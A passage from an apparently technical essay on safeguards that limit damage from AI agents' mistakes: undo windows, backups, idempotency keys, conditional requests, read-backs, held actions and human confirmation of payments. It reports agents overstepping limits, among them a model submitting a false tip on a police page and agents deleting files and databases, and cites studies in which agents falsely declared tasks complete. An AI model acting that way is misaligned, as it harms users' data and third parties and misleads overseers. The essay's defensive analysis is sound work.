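Only the ratio of *W* to *m* matters, so halving the time to discovery helps as much as doubling the window, and it uses no extra storage. A service can shorten that time by notifying the owner as soon as it receives a deletion request, provided the agent cannot intercept the message. The rate at which people discover mistakes also varies through the week. A 48-hour window that opens at five on a Friday afternoon closes at five on Sunday, before most offices have reopened.

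A more serious problem with the constant-rate assumption is that people notice some mistakes much sooner than others. Suppose they find 90% of mistakes in an average of two hours, because something stops working, and the other 10% in an average of 30 days. The overall mean is about 74 hours, so the formula predicts that a 48-hour window would miss 52% of mistakes. It would actually miss about 9%, nearly all from the slower group. For a 30-day window, the formula predicts almost no misses, but the true figure is nearly 4%. The formula thus underestimates how well a short window works and overestimates how well a long one does. These figures are invented, and none of the sources here measures how long people take to discover agents' mistakes.

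At least one case of very slow discovery is well documented. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour, one of which involved a sensitive form that Claude submitted on a real website. The website was the Philadelphia police department's page for unsolved murders, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out sending forms.

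The model sent the tip on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Nothing stopped working in the meantime, so no outage alerted anyone. One case cannot establish an average, but if mistakes that cause no outage took 72 days to find on average, 97% of them would be found after a 48-hour window had closed, and 66% after a 30-day window.

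### Version history and separate backups

Version history covers both deletion and overwriting, because the service keeps the earlier version whenever a file changes. An undo window for deletion does not help if a program overwrites a file. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude deleted Baude's current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, and Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history.

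Dropbox normally keeps a folder on a person's computer identical to a copy on its servers, so it passes on deletions too. Synchronisation alone would therefore have removed Baude's notes from the servers. The earlier versions saved them, and by Cross's account Claude could not reach those. Cross also relays an unverified report from September in which a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, including the project's local Git history. If the report is accurate, the developer also had a version history, but kept it where the agent could delete it.

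Backups are copies made on a schedule, usually of everything at once. They cover any kind of damage, including damage that nobody anticipated, but a restored copy lacks everything written since it was made. Railway offers daily, weekly and monthly backups of a volume and keeps them for 6, 27 and 89 days. These figures determine how late a customer can discover a mistake. The last good backup may already be almost a full interval old when the mistake happens, so a good copy is certain to survive only for the retention period minus one interval:

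| Schedule | Kept for | Most work lost by restoring the last good copy | A good copy certainly survives if someone finds the mistake within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 1 day before the mistake | 5 days |
| Weekly | 27 days | 7 days before the mistake | 20 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 30 days before the mistake | 59 days |

If a mistake were found after 72 days, as the false tip was, the daily and weekly copies from before the mistake would be gone. A monthly copy would survive only if Railway had made it in the 17 days before the mistake, a chance of about 57%. Customers can combine schedules, and using all three is the obvious choice because frequent copies preserve more recent work and monthly ones go back further.

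The second-to-last column doesn't include work done between the mistake and its discovery, which is also missing from the restored copy. Railway attaches the restored copy as a new volume and keeps the old one, so the customer can transfer later entries by hand. It restores backups only into the project and environment they came from.

Recovery also requires a backup that the customer can access. When denseflux asked for help, Railway's support bot replied that Railway does not restore data after actions a user initiates, including actions its own assistant takes for the user. The bot advised turning on backups and insisted that denseflux's cheaper plan included them. After denseflux posted a screenshot showing that it did not, the bot apologised and confirmed that Postgres backups required the Pro plan.

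Railway's statements about its own copies are also hard to reconcile. Abdelwahab describes disaster backups, but in *Delete Databse Recovery*, a thread started by jakesorkin, a Railway employee says that the company does not keep earlier states of Postgres databases and that recovery is the project owner's responsibility. Railway may make the disaster backups to protect against its own hardware failures and not normally offer them to customers. PocketOS got its data back, but a customer cannot rely on a copy that the host may not agree to look for.

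### Layers within the service

The dropped schema shows that an undo window for volumes is only a partial safeguard, even when the service provides it. In early May 2026, days after Railway had extended its window to the API, the command DROP SCHEMA CASCADE destroyed docrocket-mad's production tables, which held bookings, customer details and financial records. A schema is a named group of tables, and CASCADE tells the database to delete everything that depends on it too. docrocket-mad asked for help about twenty minutes later, well within a 48-hour window, but the window applied only to deleted volumes, and the command had not deleted one.

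The forum's answer, that the host cannot roll back individual queries, is true but does not fully explain the difference. A copy of a volume contains everything on it, so any copy made before the command would have included the tables. docrocket-mad pointed this out, citing Abdelwahab's description of the disaster backups, and the thread doesn't show that anyone checked for one. The real difference is that the host has an obvious moment to keep the old state when someone asks it to delete a volume, but not when someone drops a schema. Dropping a schema sends the host's storage only ordinary writes to a volume that remains in use, and nothing distinguishes them from routine ones.

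The database software has that signal because it receives the command itself. The end-to-end argument therefore applies again inside the service, with the host as the lower layer and the database as the endpoint for this kind of loss. Apache Cassandra's automatic snapshots, which prevented permanent losses in Kaya and colleagues' tests, are a safeguard in the database.

docrocket-mad suggested that Railway supply its Postgres databases with a trigger that reacts to destructive commands, or with a program that regularly exports the data to separate storage. Either would have helped here. A trigger of that kind responds to changes in the database's structure, though, so it would not catch a command that deletes every row and leaves the empty tables standing. docrocket-mad also complained that the post about PocketOS gave the impression that Railway "protects against more than it does". The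 programmers at M.I.T. drew the same sort of wrong conclusion from their network's checksum.

Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a tool for reversing losses inside a database, such as accidentally dropped tables. It can return a Postgres or MySQL database to any moment within a retention period. Postgres writes every change to a log, and with the feature turned on, the database continually sends completed pieces of this log to a separate storage bucket. To recover, the software starts from an earlier full copy and replays the log until just before the mistake. This loses much less work than going back to a daily backup, but the customer must have turned the feature on beforehand, and denseflux's plan did not include it.

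Somebody also has to find out when the mistake happened. In *Data Loss* (2026), a customer reports that a table called "_prisma_migrations" disappeared on 20 May, after which something recreated all the data tables empty. The customer quotes a log entry for a DROP TABLE command as evidence. But according to the entry, that command failed because the table no longer existed, so it can't have removed the table. Restoring the database to the second before that entry might have recovered a database that was already damaged. Railway's support bot said that Railway does not recover data after destructive commands run against a database, which is much the same answer that docrocket-mad had received.

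Even the database cannot detect some mistakes. If an agent moves fifty car reservations to the wrong week, the database receives fifty valid updates. The reservation software could keep a history of each booking, which a clerk could use to reverse the agent's changes without undoing everyone else's work. Each layer's undo covers losses that the layers below it cannot distinguish from normal use. A full copy from a lower layer still helps when the higher layer has no history or has lost it.

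### Effects outside the service's records

All these methods restore records that the service holds, but they cannot make someone forget what they have read. The Philadelphia police can erase a false tip, but that would not recover the time if a detective had spent a week looking for the person it described. In fact the tip never reached an investigator, because the department's system flagged it as spam for reasons officials did not explain. That was also a safeguard at the service, and it worked without any information about who had sent the tip or why, but nobody could have counted on it.

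The same is true of a private document sent to the wrong person or a password published in a code repository. Extra copies can make matters worse, because the data can leak from each of them.

For effects of this kind, the service can only delay the action itself, which users find much harder to accept than a delayed deletion. A deleted volume can disappear from the customer's view at once while the service keeps the data for 48 hours, so the customer hardly notices the delay. An email has no such intermediate state, because it is of no use until it is delivered. A mail provider might hold each message for ten minutes so that the sender can cancel it. If people take 12 hours on average to discover a wrongly sent message, the formula gives e^(−0.014), so about 99% of discoveries would come too late. Holding every message for 48 hours would reduce that to 2%, but few people would use such a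 service.

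## Repeated requests, outdated information and proof of completion

An email or payment that can't be undone should at least go out only once, and only while the facts behind it still hold. Someone should also be able to confirm afterwards that it went through. Meeting these requirements takes both the runtime, which holds the intended action and the facts it was based on, and the service, which holds the history and the current record.

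### Repeats that look new

A network may deliver the same message twice, typically because some part of it timed out waiting for a reply and resent the message. Saltzer and colleagues point out that the network can discard copies it made itself. But an application that gets no answer may also try again, and the network treats the second request as a new message. Their example is someone who gets no response from a remote computer and starts another login. Only the application can recognise its own repeats, so it needs a way to suppress them. The same mechanism also removes the network's copies, so the network doesn't have to.

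The 1984 paper treats acknowledgements in the same way. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the Internet, returned a packet called "Request For Next Message" whenever it delivered a message to a host. This helped control congestion but was of little use to applications. The sender needed confirmation of whether the host had acted on the message, and a host could crash after receiving it but before acting. Only the application on that host could report "I did it" or "I didn't".

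Suppose an agent's runtime sends a payment request to a bank and receives no reply. The network may have lost the request, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. The runtime cannot distinguish these cases from the missing reply alone. If it sends the request again, the bank may pay twice, and if it gives up, the bill may stay unpaid.

### Idempotency keys

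An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a particular volume is idempotent, but paying someone $40 is not. An idempotency key is a label that makes such a payment safe to repeat. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how the payment company handles these keys, and Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, proposed a common format for web services. Their draft expired in April 2026, but PayPal, Square and others already use similar keys. The method has four steps:

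1. **Creation.** Before its first attempt, the caller makes a unique key, usually a long random string, and sends it with the request.
2. **Storage.** The service finds no record of the key, so it performs the operation and saves the key with its answer.
3. **Comparison.** When the key arrives again, the service compares the new request with the original. If the details differ, it returns an error, since the caller has probably reused a key by mistake.
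4. **Replay.** If the details match, the service returns the saved answer without repeating the operation. If the original is still running, the draft has the service report a conflict, and the caller should wait and try again with the same key.

The key thus links the caller's intention to the service's history.

Services keep keys for a limited time. Under the older version of its API, Stripe may discard a key after 24 hours and then treat a request that reuses it as new. The newer version has a 30-day window. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a study of payment software, observes that a key protects against duplicates only if the service keeps it for longer than the longest possible delay between two attempts, and that the IETF draft gives callers no way to check this. Agents make long delays likely. An agent that stops on Friday afternoon to wait for a person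 may resume on Monday with a key that Stripe has discarded. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises callers in this position not to retry with either the old key or a new one until they have found out what happened to the original request.

### A $40 refund that times out

Suppose a customer pays $120 for three lamps at $40 each, and one arrives broken. The shop's agent requests a $40 refund, and the payment company issues it, but the reply is lost. The agent then plans the step again and writes a new refund call. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, a caller can make partial refunds repeatedly until the whole charge is refunded, so the limit on the amount would not stop a second $40 refund. If the customer had ordered only one lamp, the service would have refused a second refund even without an idempotency key.

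Whether the customer gets $40 or $80 depends on how the software makes the key. The table also shows what happens if a second lamp turns out to be broken while the service still has the key.

| Key made from | Total refunded after the repeat | Total refunded after the second lamp |
|---|---|---|
| New random string for each call | $80 (should be $40) | $120 (should be $80) |
| Order number and the word "refund" | $40 | $40 (should be $80) |
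| Order number and the return number of the lamp | $40 | $80 |

A key made from the order and a vague purpose prevents the duplicate refund but also blocks the legitimate refund for the second lamp. Stripe would replay the saved response, which reports a successful refund, so the agent could wrongly tell the customer that more money was on its way. Stripe marks replayed responses with a header, and a runtime can avoid this mistake by passing that information on to the model.

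The return number works because it identifies one obligation. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking workflows that AI models generate, takes a similar approach. In one example, an agent tries to charge a card twice for one hotel deposit by changing only the payment company's key. The system rejects the second charge or sends it for review because its own records already link that deposit to a payment.

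If nobody has recorded the purpose of a call, software can only guess it from the call's contents. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute a key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. This suits a wrapper that keeps the key and reuses it for its own retries. But if a runtime recomputed the key after replanning, with one-hour blocks, a refund at 1:59 and its repeat at 2:01 would get different keys. Separate refunds for two lamps at 2:05 and 2:40 would get the same key.

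Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured this trade-off on recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps. They looked at cases in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent rewrote the code and carried on. They estimated that about one in four of these recoveries left lasting harm. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in their sample, 20 duplicated something. Keys derived from the contents of each call would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30, depending on which details the key included. But the keys would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 recoveries. For example, an agent may need to add the same product again after emptying a cart. The other ten harmful recoveries deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which duplicate suppression is not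 meant to catch.

### Looking before trying again

A careful agent might do without keys by checking whether the refund went through before sending another. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests how well this works. In 25,930 runs, nine recent models carried out tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases on six simulated services. Li made requests fail in controlled ways and kept a hidden record of every effect. Most instructions told the agent to do everything exactly once.

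When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. The agent had received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check.

Better models cannot fully solve the problem of late requests. Li proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the network has lost the request for good, so the agent must eventually send it again to finish the task. In the other, the request is still on its way. Until it arrives, every lookup gives the same result in both situations, so an agent that resends in one also resends in the other. If the delay is longer than the agent waits before resending, the action happens twice.

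Waiting helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. With the fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking produced the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. With keys available on every operation that needed one, agents succeeded in 92% of runs and took less than a minute.

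Li also compared services on which only billing and one social network accepted keys with services that accepted them wherever a repeat could do harm. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate for four of the models:

| What went wrong | Keys on a few operations | Keys wherever needed |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service acted but reported an error | 21% | 6% |
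| The service did half of a batch before the timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The request took effect late | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached a key in 98% of runs when they could. The remaining late-request duplicates came from agents that sent their first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. This is strong evidence that services should accept keys, although the services in these runs were simulated and real delays may follow a different pattern.

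The experiment also illustrates the danger of handling retries in lower-level software that lacks the context of the task. When a software library automatically resent failed requests, the share of runs with the right result fell from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the action before the model could check anything.

Models reused their keys reliably in Li's tests, where they usually only had to resend a call. They are less reliable when they rewrite the step. In a pilot by Trofimov and Novikov with one small model and 17 cases, the model gave the same operation a new key, and requiring keys did not detectably reduce harm. Trofimov and Novikov also cite a study of stronger models recovering from crashes, in which 29 of 66 recoveries used a new key. The runtime should therefore create the key, tie it to the operation's purpose and save it before the first attempt, so that the model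 cannot replace it when it makes a new plan.

### Conditional requests

A key identifies a repeated request but doesn't detect whether the facts behind the request have changed. A service can check for such changes with conditional requests, which *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) defines for the web, partly to stop one program from unknowingly overwriting another's change. When a caller reads a record, the service also returns a tag that identifies the current version. The caller sends this tag back with its change, and the service refuses the change if the record's tag is no longer the same.

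Suppose an agent lists unused storage volumes at 9 a.m. At noon, a colleague attaches one of them to a new database, and at 1 p.m. the agent asks the service to delete it. If the tag changes when a volume is attached, the service rejects the request.

Amazon's S3 storage service has offered this check for deletions since September 2025. The owner can also require every caller to send a tag, so that the check applies to scripts and careless agents too, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025). The check applies only to an object's current version, so it does not protect older versions.

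The check works only if the runtime sends the tag the record had when the model made its decision. If the runtime fetches a new tag just before deleting, the check misses any change made between the decision and the fetch. The same problem can occur when the runtime retries a deletion the service has refused. http.dev's *if match* advises callers to fetch the record again, reapply their change and resubmit with the new tag. That is sensible for an edit, but after a refused deletion, the agent needs to reconsider whether to delete the record at all.

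Conditional requests can also stop duplicates. Saltzer and colleagues describe SWALLOW, a storage system in which every write named an object and a version, so the system could recognise repeated writes without help from the network. Similarly, Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes a check in which the caller can state how much of a charge it believes the shop has already refunded, and Wix refuses the refund if the figure is wrong. In the lamp example, the original request and its repeat would both state $0, so only the first to arrive could succeed. A refund for the second lamp would state $40 and go through without the caller having to describe its purpose.

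Wix says callers can leave the figure out if they look up the total immediately before refunding. This is unsafe after a timeout because, as Li explains, the lookup may show $0 while the original request is still on its way. Stating the figure would prevent a duplicate refund even then. It would not help if the agent saw that $40 had already gone out, mistook it for a different refund, and sent another $40 with the correct total.

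A conditional request establishes that the target is as the caller last saw it, so it doesn't help a caller who has picked the wrong target. At PocketOS, nothing suggests that the volume's record changed between the agent's decision and its call. If the agent had fetched the current tag and sent it with the deletion, Railway would have found a match. The same is true of antjanlaban, who deleted the wrong one of two volumes.

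### Reading back the result

In careful file transfer, the receiving program reads the finished copy back from disk and computes its checksum. Similarly, after making a change, an agent can request the record from the service and compare it with what the task required. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this check. In Li's main experiment, agents declared the task complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

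The comparison must cover everything that matters. In one task used by Mansoor and colleagues, an agent records an invoice. A check that the invoice exists would pass even if the service had saved only half of its fields, so the check must also compare the invoice number and the amount. Their software allows three results: the change is present, it is absent, or its status is unclear. The third is necessary because some services take a while to show recent changes. Li found that a misleading lookup could be worse than none. Agents duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up, but 13% of otherwise similar actions they could not. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always had the right answer.

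Even with stable keys, the runtime still needs to ask the service what happened after a crash. Xu (2026) cites the end-to-end argument in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* and compares several designs by crashing an agent runtime at chosen moments. With stable keys and a service that checked them, none of 200 interrupted or repeated actions took effect twice, compared with 117 of 200 in simpler designs. But when Xu switched off the step that asks the service what happened, the runtime could not establish the outcome of any of the 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash, even though the service had prevented duplicates. The fully protected design had about one-seventh the throughput of the least protected one.

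Even a perfect read-back comes too late to prevent a mistake in a final action. A sender who finds that a file's checksum is wrong can resend the original, but by the time an agent reads back a payment and finds that it went to the wrong person, the money has already gone. Reading back is still worth doing where the service has an undo window, because it can reveal the mistake while there is time to reverse it. In a batch of fifty refunds, checking the first one before sending the rest would limit a repeated mistake to one customer.

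A read-back also has to test something the principal cares about. At PocketOS, comparing the result with the agent's request would have shown no problem, but checking whether the reservation software still worked would have shown one immediately.

### Holding final actions until the end

Reading back cannot recall a sent email, so some designs delay the email until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation. Its runtime lets the reservations go ahead, because it can cancel them later, but holds the email until every step has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar design, which holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks the task as a whole before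 releasing them.

When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of calls fail in simulated retail work, *Atomix* completed 57% of tasks without leaving stray effects. Most alternatives completed between 0 and 7%, but one that restored an earlier checkpoint and replayed the work completed 53%, so the recovery results alone are not a reason to prefer *Atomix* to it. Its advantage was clearer in a separate test of irreversible actions, where it held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

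That result depends on whether someone has correctly classified email as irreversible and routed it through the runtime. While the runtime holds a message, the agent receives only a notice that it is queued. Like the ARPANET's acknowledgement, this notice confirms that the message was received but not that it was acted on, so the agent cannot yet treat the message as sent.

Holding actions back also can't guarantee that several final actions all happen or none do. If the runtime releases two payments, the second can fail after the first has gone through. Saltzer and colleagues note that such cases need a two-phase commit, in which every service first confirms that it is ready and none finishes until all have confirmed. A runtime cannot add this if the services do not offer it.

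*Atomix* also does not check whether a task was a good idea. A task that deletes the wrong volume would go through if it ran without errors. A developer can attach a further check just before the final release, but that check needs someone or something able to recognise that the volume is the wrong one.

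## Asking a person to confirm

The principal is the natural party to make that final check, because they know what the task was for. If the agent must ask before it acts, the principal can compare the planned action with what they wanted. This looks like the end-to-end check that no program can make, but the principal sees only a description of the action and answers through software that other parties control. The quality of the check depends on who writes the question, who displays it, who verifies the answer and what the answer authorises.

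Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to pay a 900-euro invoice from a carpenter called Huber. The agent copies an account number from an old email, but the account belongs to a former supplier called Maier. The agent prepares a transfer to that account and summarises it as "900 euros to Huber", although the money would go to Maier.

### A prompt from the runtime

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most products ask about one command at a time. The runtime handles the whole exchange:

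1. The model proposes the transfer, and the runtime pauses before sending it.
2. The runtime shows the owner the call, a summary of it, or only a request for permission.
3. The owner allows or refuses it.
4. If the owner allows it, the runtime sends the request to the bank.

If the prompt contains only the model's summary, the owner sees Huber's name and approves. If it contains the raw call, the owner can see Maier's account number but has to compare it with the invoice to notice anything wrong. According to the survey, raw commands usually give technical users, but not other people, enough information to judge an action, and a bare "Allow this action?" doesn't give anyone enough.

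Approval can also cover more than the person has seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The bank receives the same request whether the owner read the prompt, clicked through it or had turned prompts off, so it doesn't know whether anyone approved the transfer.

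### A hold at the service

The bank can instead ask the owner itself:

1. The runtime sends the transfer request.
2. The bank records the transfer as pending and moves no money.
3. The bank describes the pending transfer in a message to the owner's phone.
4. The owner accepts or refuses in the bank's app.
5. The bank carries out the transfer it has on record, or cancels it.

Asking the owner to confirm through a separate channel covers every program that holds the token. It also stops the agent from answering for the owner, provided the agent has no access to that channel. A confirmation email offers little protection if the agent manages the owner's inbox.

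Whether the owner discovers the mistake depends on where the bank gets the payee's name. If the agent's request paired the name "Huber" with Maier's account number, and the bank repeats that name, its message contains the same error as the agent's summary.

The payment company Stripe has a wallet for agents called Link. *Enable agents to spend* describes how an agent requests a specific amount for a specific seller, and the customer approves the request on Link's website or in its app. Link then issues a payment credential that works once. Link requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, for each approval, so the agent can't approve its own request. But the agent writes the explanation the customer reads, which must be at least 100 characters long, and it also supplies the seller's name when it asks for a virtual card. Link identifies the seller itself for two other kinds of credential,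 which is safer because the agent's mistake about the seller can't carry over into that part of the request.

### Approval tied to the amount and payee

European law requires some payment approvals to apply to one exact transfer. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* calls this "dynamic linking". It covers remote electronic payments for which the bank must authenticate the customer strictly. A common version uses text messages, as Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, describe:

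1. The bank receives the transfer request and sends the amount, the account number and a code to the owner's phone.
2. The owner checks the details against the payment they meant to make.
3. The owner enters the code on the computer that requested the transfer.
4. The bank accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.

Under Article 5, any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code, and the bank must protect the details it displays from tampering. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the listed payees. The code may come from a one-time password, a digital signature or another method (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

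For example, the bank could calculate

code = *f*(secret key, amount, account number, one-time number),

where *f* is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. If the agent obtained a code for Huber's account and then submitted Maier's, the bank's calculation would give a different result and the transfer would fail. The European Banking Authority's answer in EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows codes that don't include the account number at all, as long as the bank meets the other requirements. A bank could, for instance, store a random code next to the transfer it belongs to.

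An agent that received an ordinary login code could use it for a different transfer. Dynamic linking ties the code to the transfer the person approved, so it would help when an agent goes beyond that approval, as in most of the advisories Santos-Grueiro examined.

The code does not correct a mistake made before the approval. In the example, the account number was already Maier's when the bank issued the code, so the code is valid for Maier's account. The owner can catch the error only by reading the message. The EBA points out that the rule doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and that an account number can be enough. In an experiment reported by Alzomai and colleagues, 21% of users did not notice that half the digits of the account number had changed. When only one of the eight digits was different, 61% of the attacks succeeded.

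European banks now have a better source for the name. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that before a transfer in euros, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name fits the account. The payee's bank can answer "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". For "Huber" with Maier's account number, the answer should be "no match". If the agent had also entered Maier's name, the name would match the account, but the owner would see Maier's name in the bank's message.

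| | Prompt from the runtime | Hold at the bank | Code tied to the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the question | The runtime or the model | The bank, possibly repeating the agent's text | The bank, possibly repeating the agent's text |
| Who displays it | The runtime | The bank's app | The owner's phone |
| Who verifies the answer | The runtime | The bank | The bank |
| What the answer authorises | Whatever the runtime then sends | The transfer on hold | That amount to that payee |
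| Whether the owner can see the error | Only by checking the account number, if the prompt includes it | Yes, if the bank checks the name; otherwise only from the account number | Yes, if the bank checks the name; otherwise only from the account number |

The hold and the code reveal the error equally well because the bank writes the question in both cases. The code adds protection when the approval passes through the agent on its way back to the bank. If the owner answers in the bank's own app and the bank executes the transfer it stored, the agent cannot change anything in between.

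### Signed approvals for other actions

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposed a general version of the hold to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the Internet's technical standards. In its main example, a traveller discusses coach and business class at length with an agent, then tells it to go ahead, and the agent books business class by mistake.

Under CHEQ, the airline's server would determine that an agent had made the request and that the airline's policy required confirmation, perhaps because the flight cost more than $100. It would hold the booking and send back a link to a confirmation server, which the runtime would pass to the traveller. After the traveller logged in, the confirmation server would fetch a description of the booking, written and signed by the airline, that included the flight, date and price. If the traveller accepted, the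 confirmation server would add its own signature and return the description to the airline, which would then complete the booking.

The model therefore has no part in writing the question or delivering the answer. The confirmation server can belong to the airline or to a company the traveller trusts to handle approvals for many services. In another version of the 900-euro transfer, the agent would ask the bank only to "transfer funds", and the owner would type the account number into the bank's own page. The agent could not choose the wrong account, though the owner could still mistype the number.

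CHEQ is a draft, not a standard. It left the signature format undecided, and IETF's *CHEQ* page lists it as expired. In a later proposal, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a named person signs a digital fingerprint of one exact action, together with a one-time number and a validity period. Another, *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), also calls for approvals that others can verify afterwards.

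Payment companies are developing a similar method for purchases. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller signs the shopping basket and the user signs a "mandate" tied to that basket. The agent assembles the mandate, but a "trusted surface" must display it and collect the user's consent. No language model may run that surface. The seller then checks that the mandate matches the basket it signed. The protocol requires these precautions because the agent carries the documents between the parties and could alter them. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, for further development.

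### How carefully people answer

None of these designs helps if the person approves without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when asked about the work as a whole.

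Anthropic also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the automatic check it compared them with. Still, the setting alone probably doesn't explain such a high error rate.

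The automatic check missed only 116 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused six of those, or about 5%. Routinely asking a person to confirm the commands that passed the automatic check would therefore have caught very few more. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that a program had flagged, but this experiment did not test that.

Many users stop reading prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also approved requests repeatedly. The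 study suggests this may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver more than growing trust.

People outside the software industry did better in a short test with plainer questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

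| How the group made decisions | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model handled some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The groups that saw fewer prompts approved more of the unrequested actions, which suggests that the number of prompts was not the main problem. In the group with rules, 17 of the 29 people asked about permanently deleting an old work timesheet let the agent do it. The comparison is limited because the three designs differed in several ways, people who had chosen "never" did not see the relevant prompts, and eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will read carefully just because they are asked less often.

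### When nobody is there to answer

An agent may work overnight, when nobody is available to ask. A confirmation system can then refuse the action, wait, or rely on permission a person gave earlier.

Refusing is the safest of these but can leave the task unfinished. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, unattended Claude Code runs that start in manual mode deny any call that needs approval unless the developer has approved it through a rule or another program. A Link request expires after 30 minutes without an answer. Waiting longer gives the person time to return, but the facts behind the action may change meanwhile, so the service should check them again before it acts.

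AP2 also lets the user give permission in advance. The user signs a mandate, a set of constraints that names the agent's cryptographic key. The agent can later sign a particular purchase with that key, and the seller and the payment provider check that the purchase satisfies the constraints. The protocol recommends that these mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent to use the same mandate again unless the other side has rejected the first attempt, so that one permission doesn't cover several purchases.

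For the 900-euro invoice, the owner could sign a permission to pay up to that amount to Huber's account. A bank that enforced it would refuse a transfer to Maier's account even if the owner was asleep. But this works only if the owner enters Huber's account number or checks it before signing. If the agent fills in Maier's number and the owner signs without checking, the bank would allow the transfer to Maier.

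People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. Yan's participants could have settled whole categories of action with "allow" or "never", but they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. Those rules postpone the decision until the action comes up, which doesn't help when an agent is working overnight.

### Sparing ordinary scripts

A confirmation built into the service also affects callers that don't need it. If a company runs a tested script every night to delete temporary storage volumes, and the service asks about each deletion, the script has to wait until morning for an answer. Saltzer and colleagues describe this drawback of putting a function in a shared layer, where it burdens every application.

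CHEQ proposes asking a person to confirm only when an agent makes the request. The service could recognise agents by the identity attached to their tokens, their network addresses or the accounts they use. This works for agents that identify themselves, but it would probably have missed the agent at PocketOS, whose request could equally have come from a script.

A stricter arrangement would require confirmation by default and exempt particular tokens. The company could give its nightly script a token that can delete only temporary volumes without confirmation. An agent that found this token could misuse it, but only on those volumes. Companies would have to do the work of setting up an exemption for each existing script, but only once per script, instead of confirming deletions every night.

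### Asking only when nobody can undo the action

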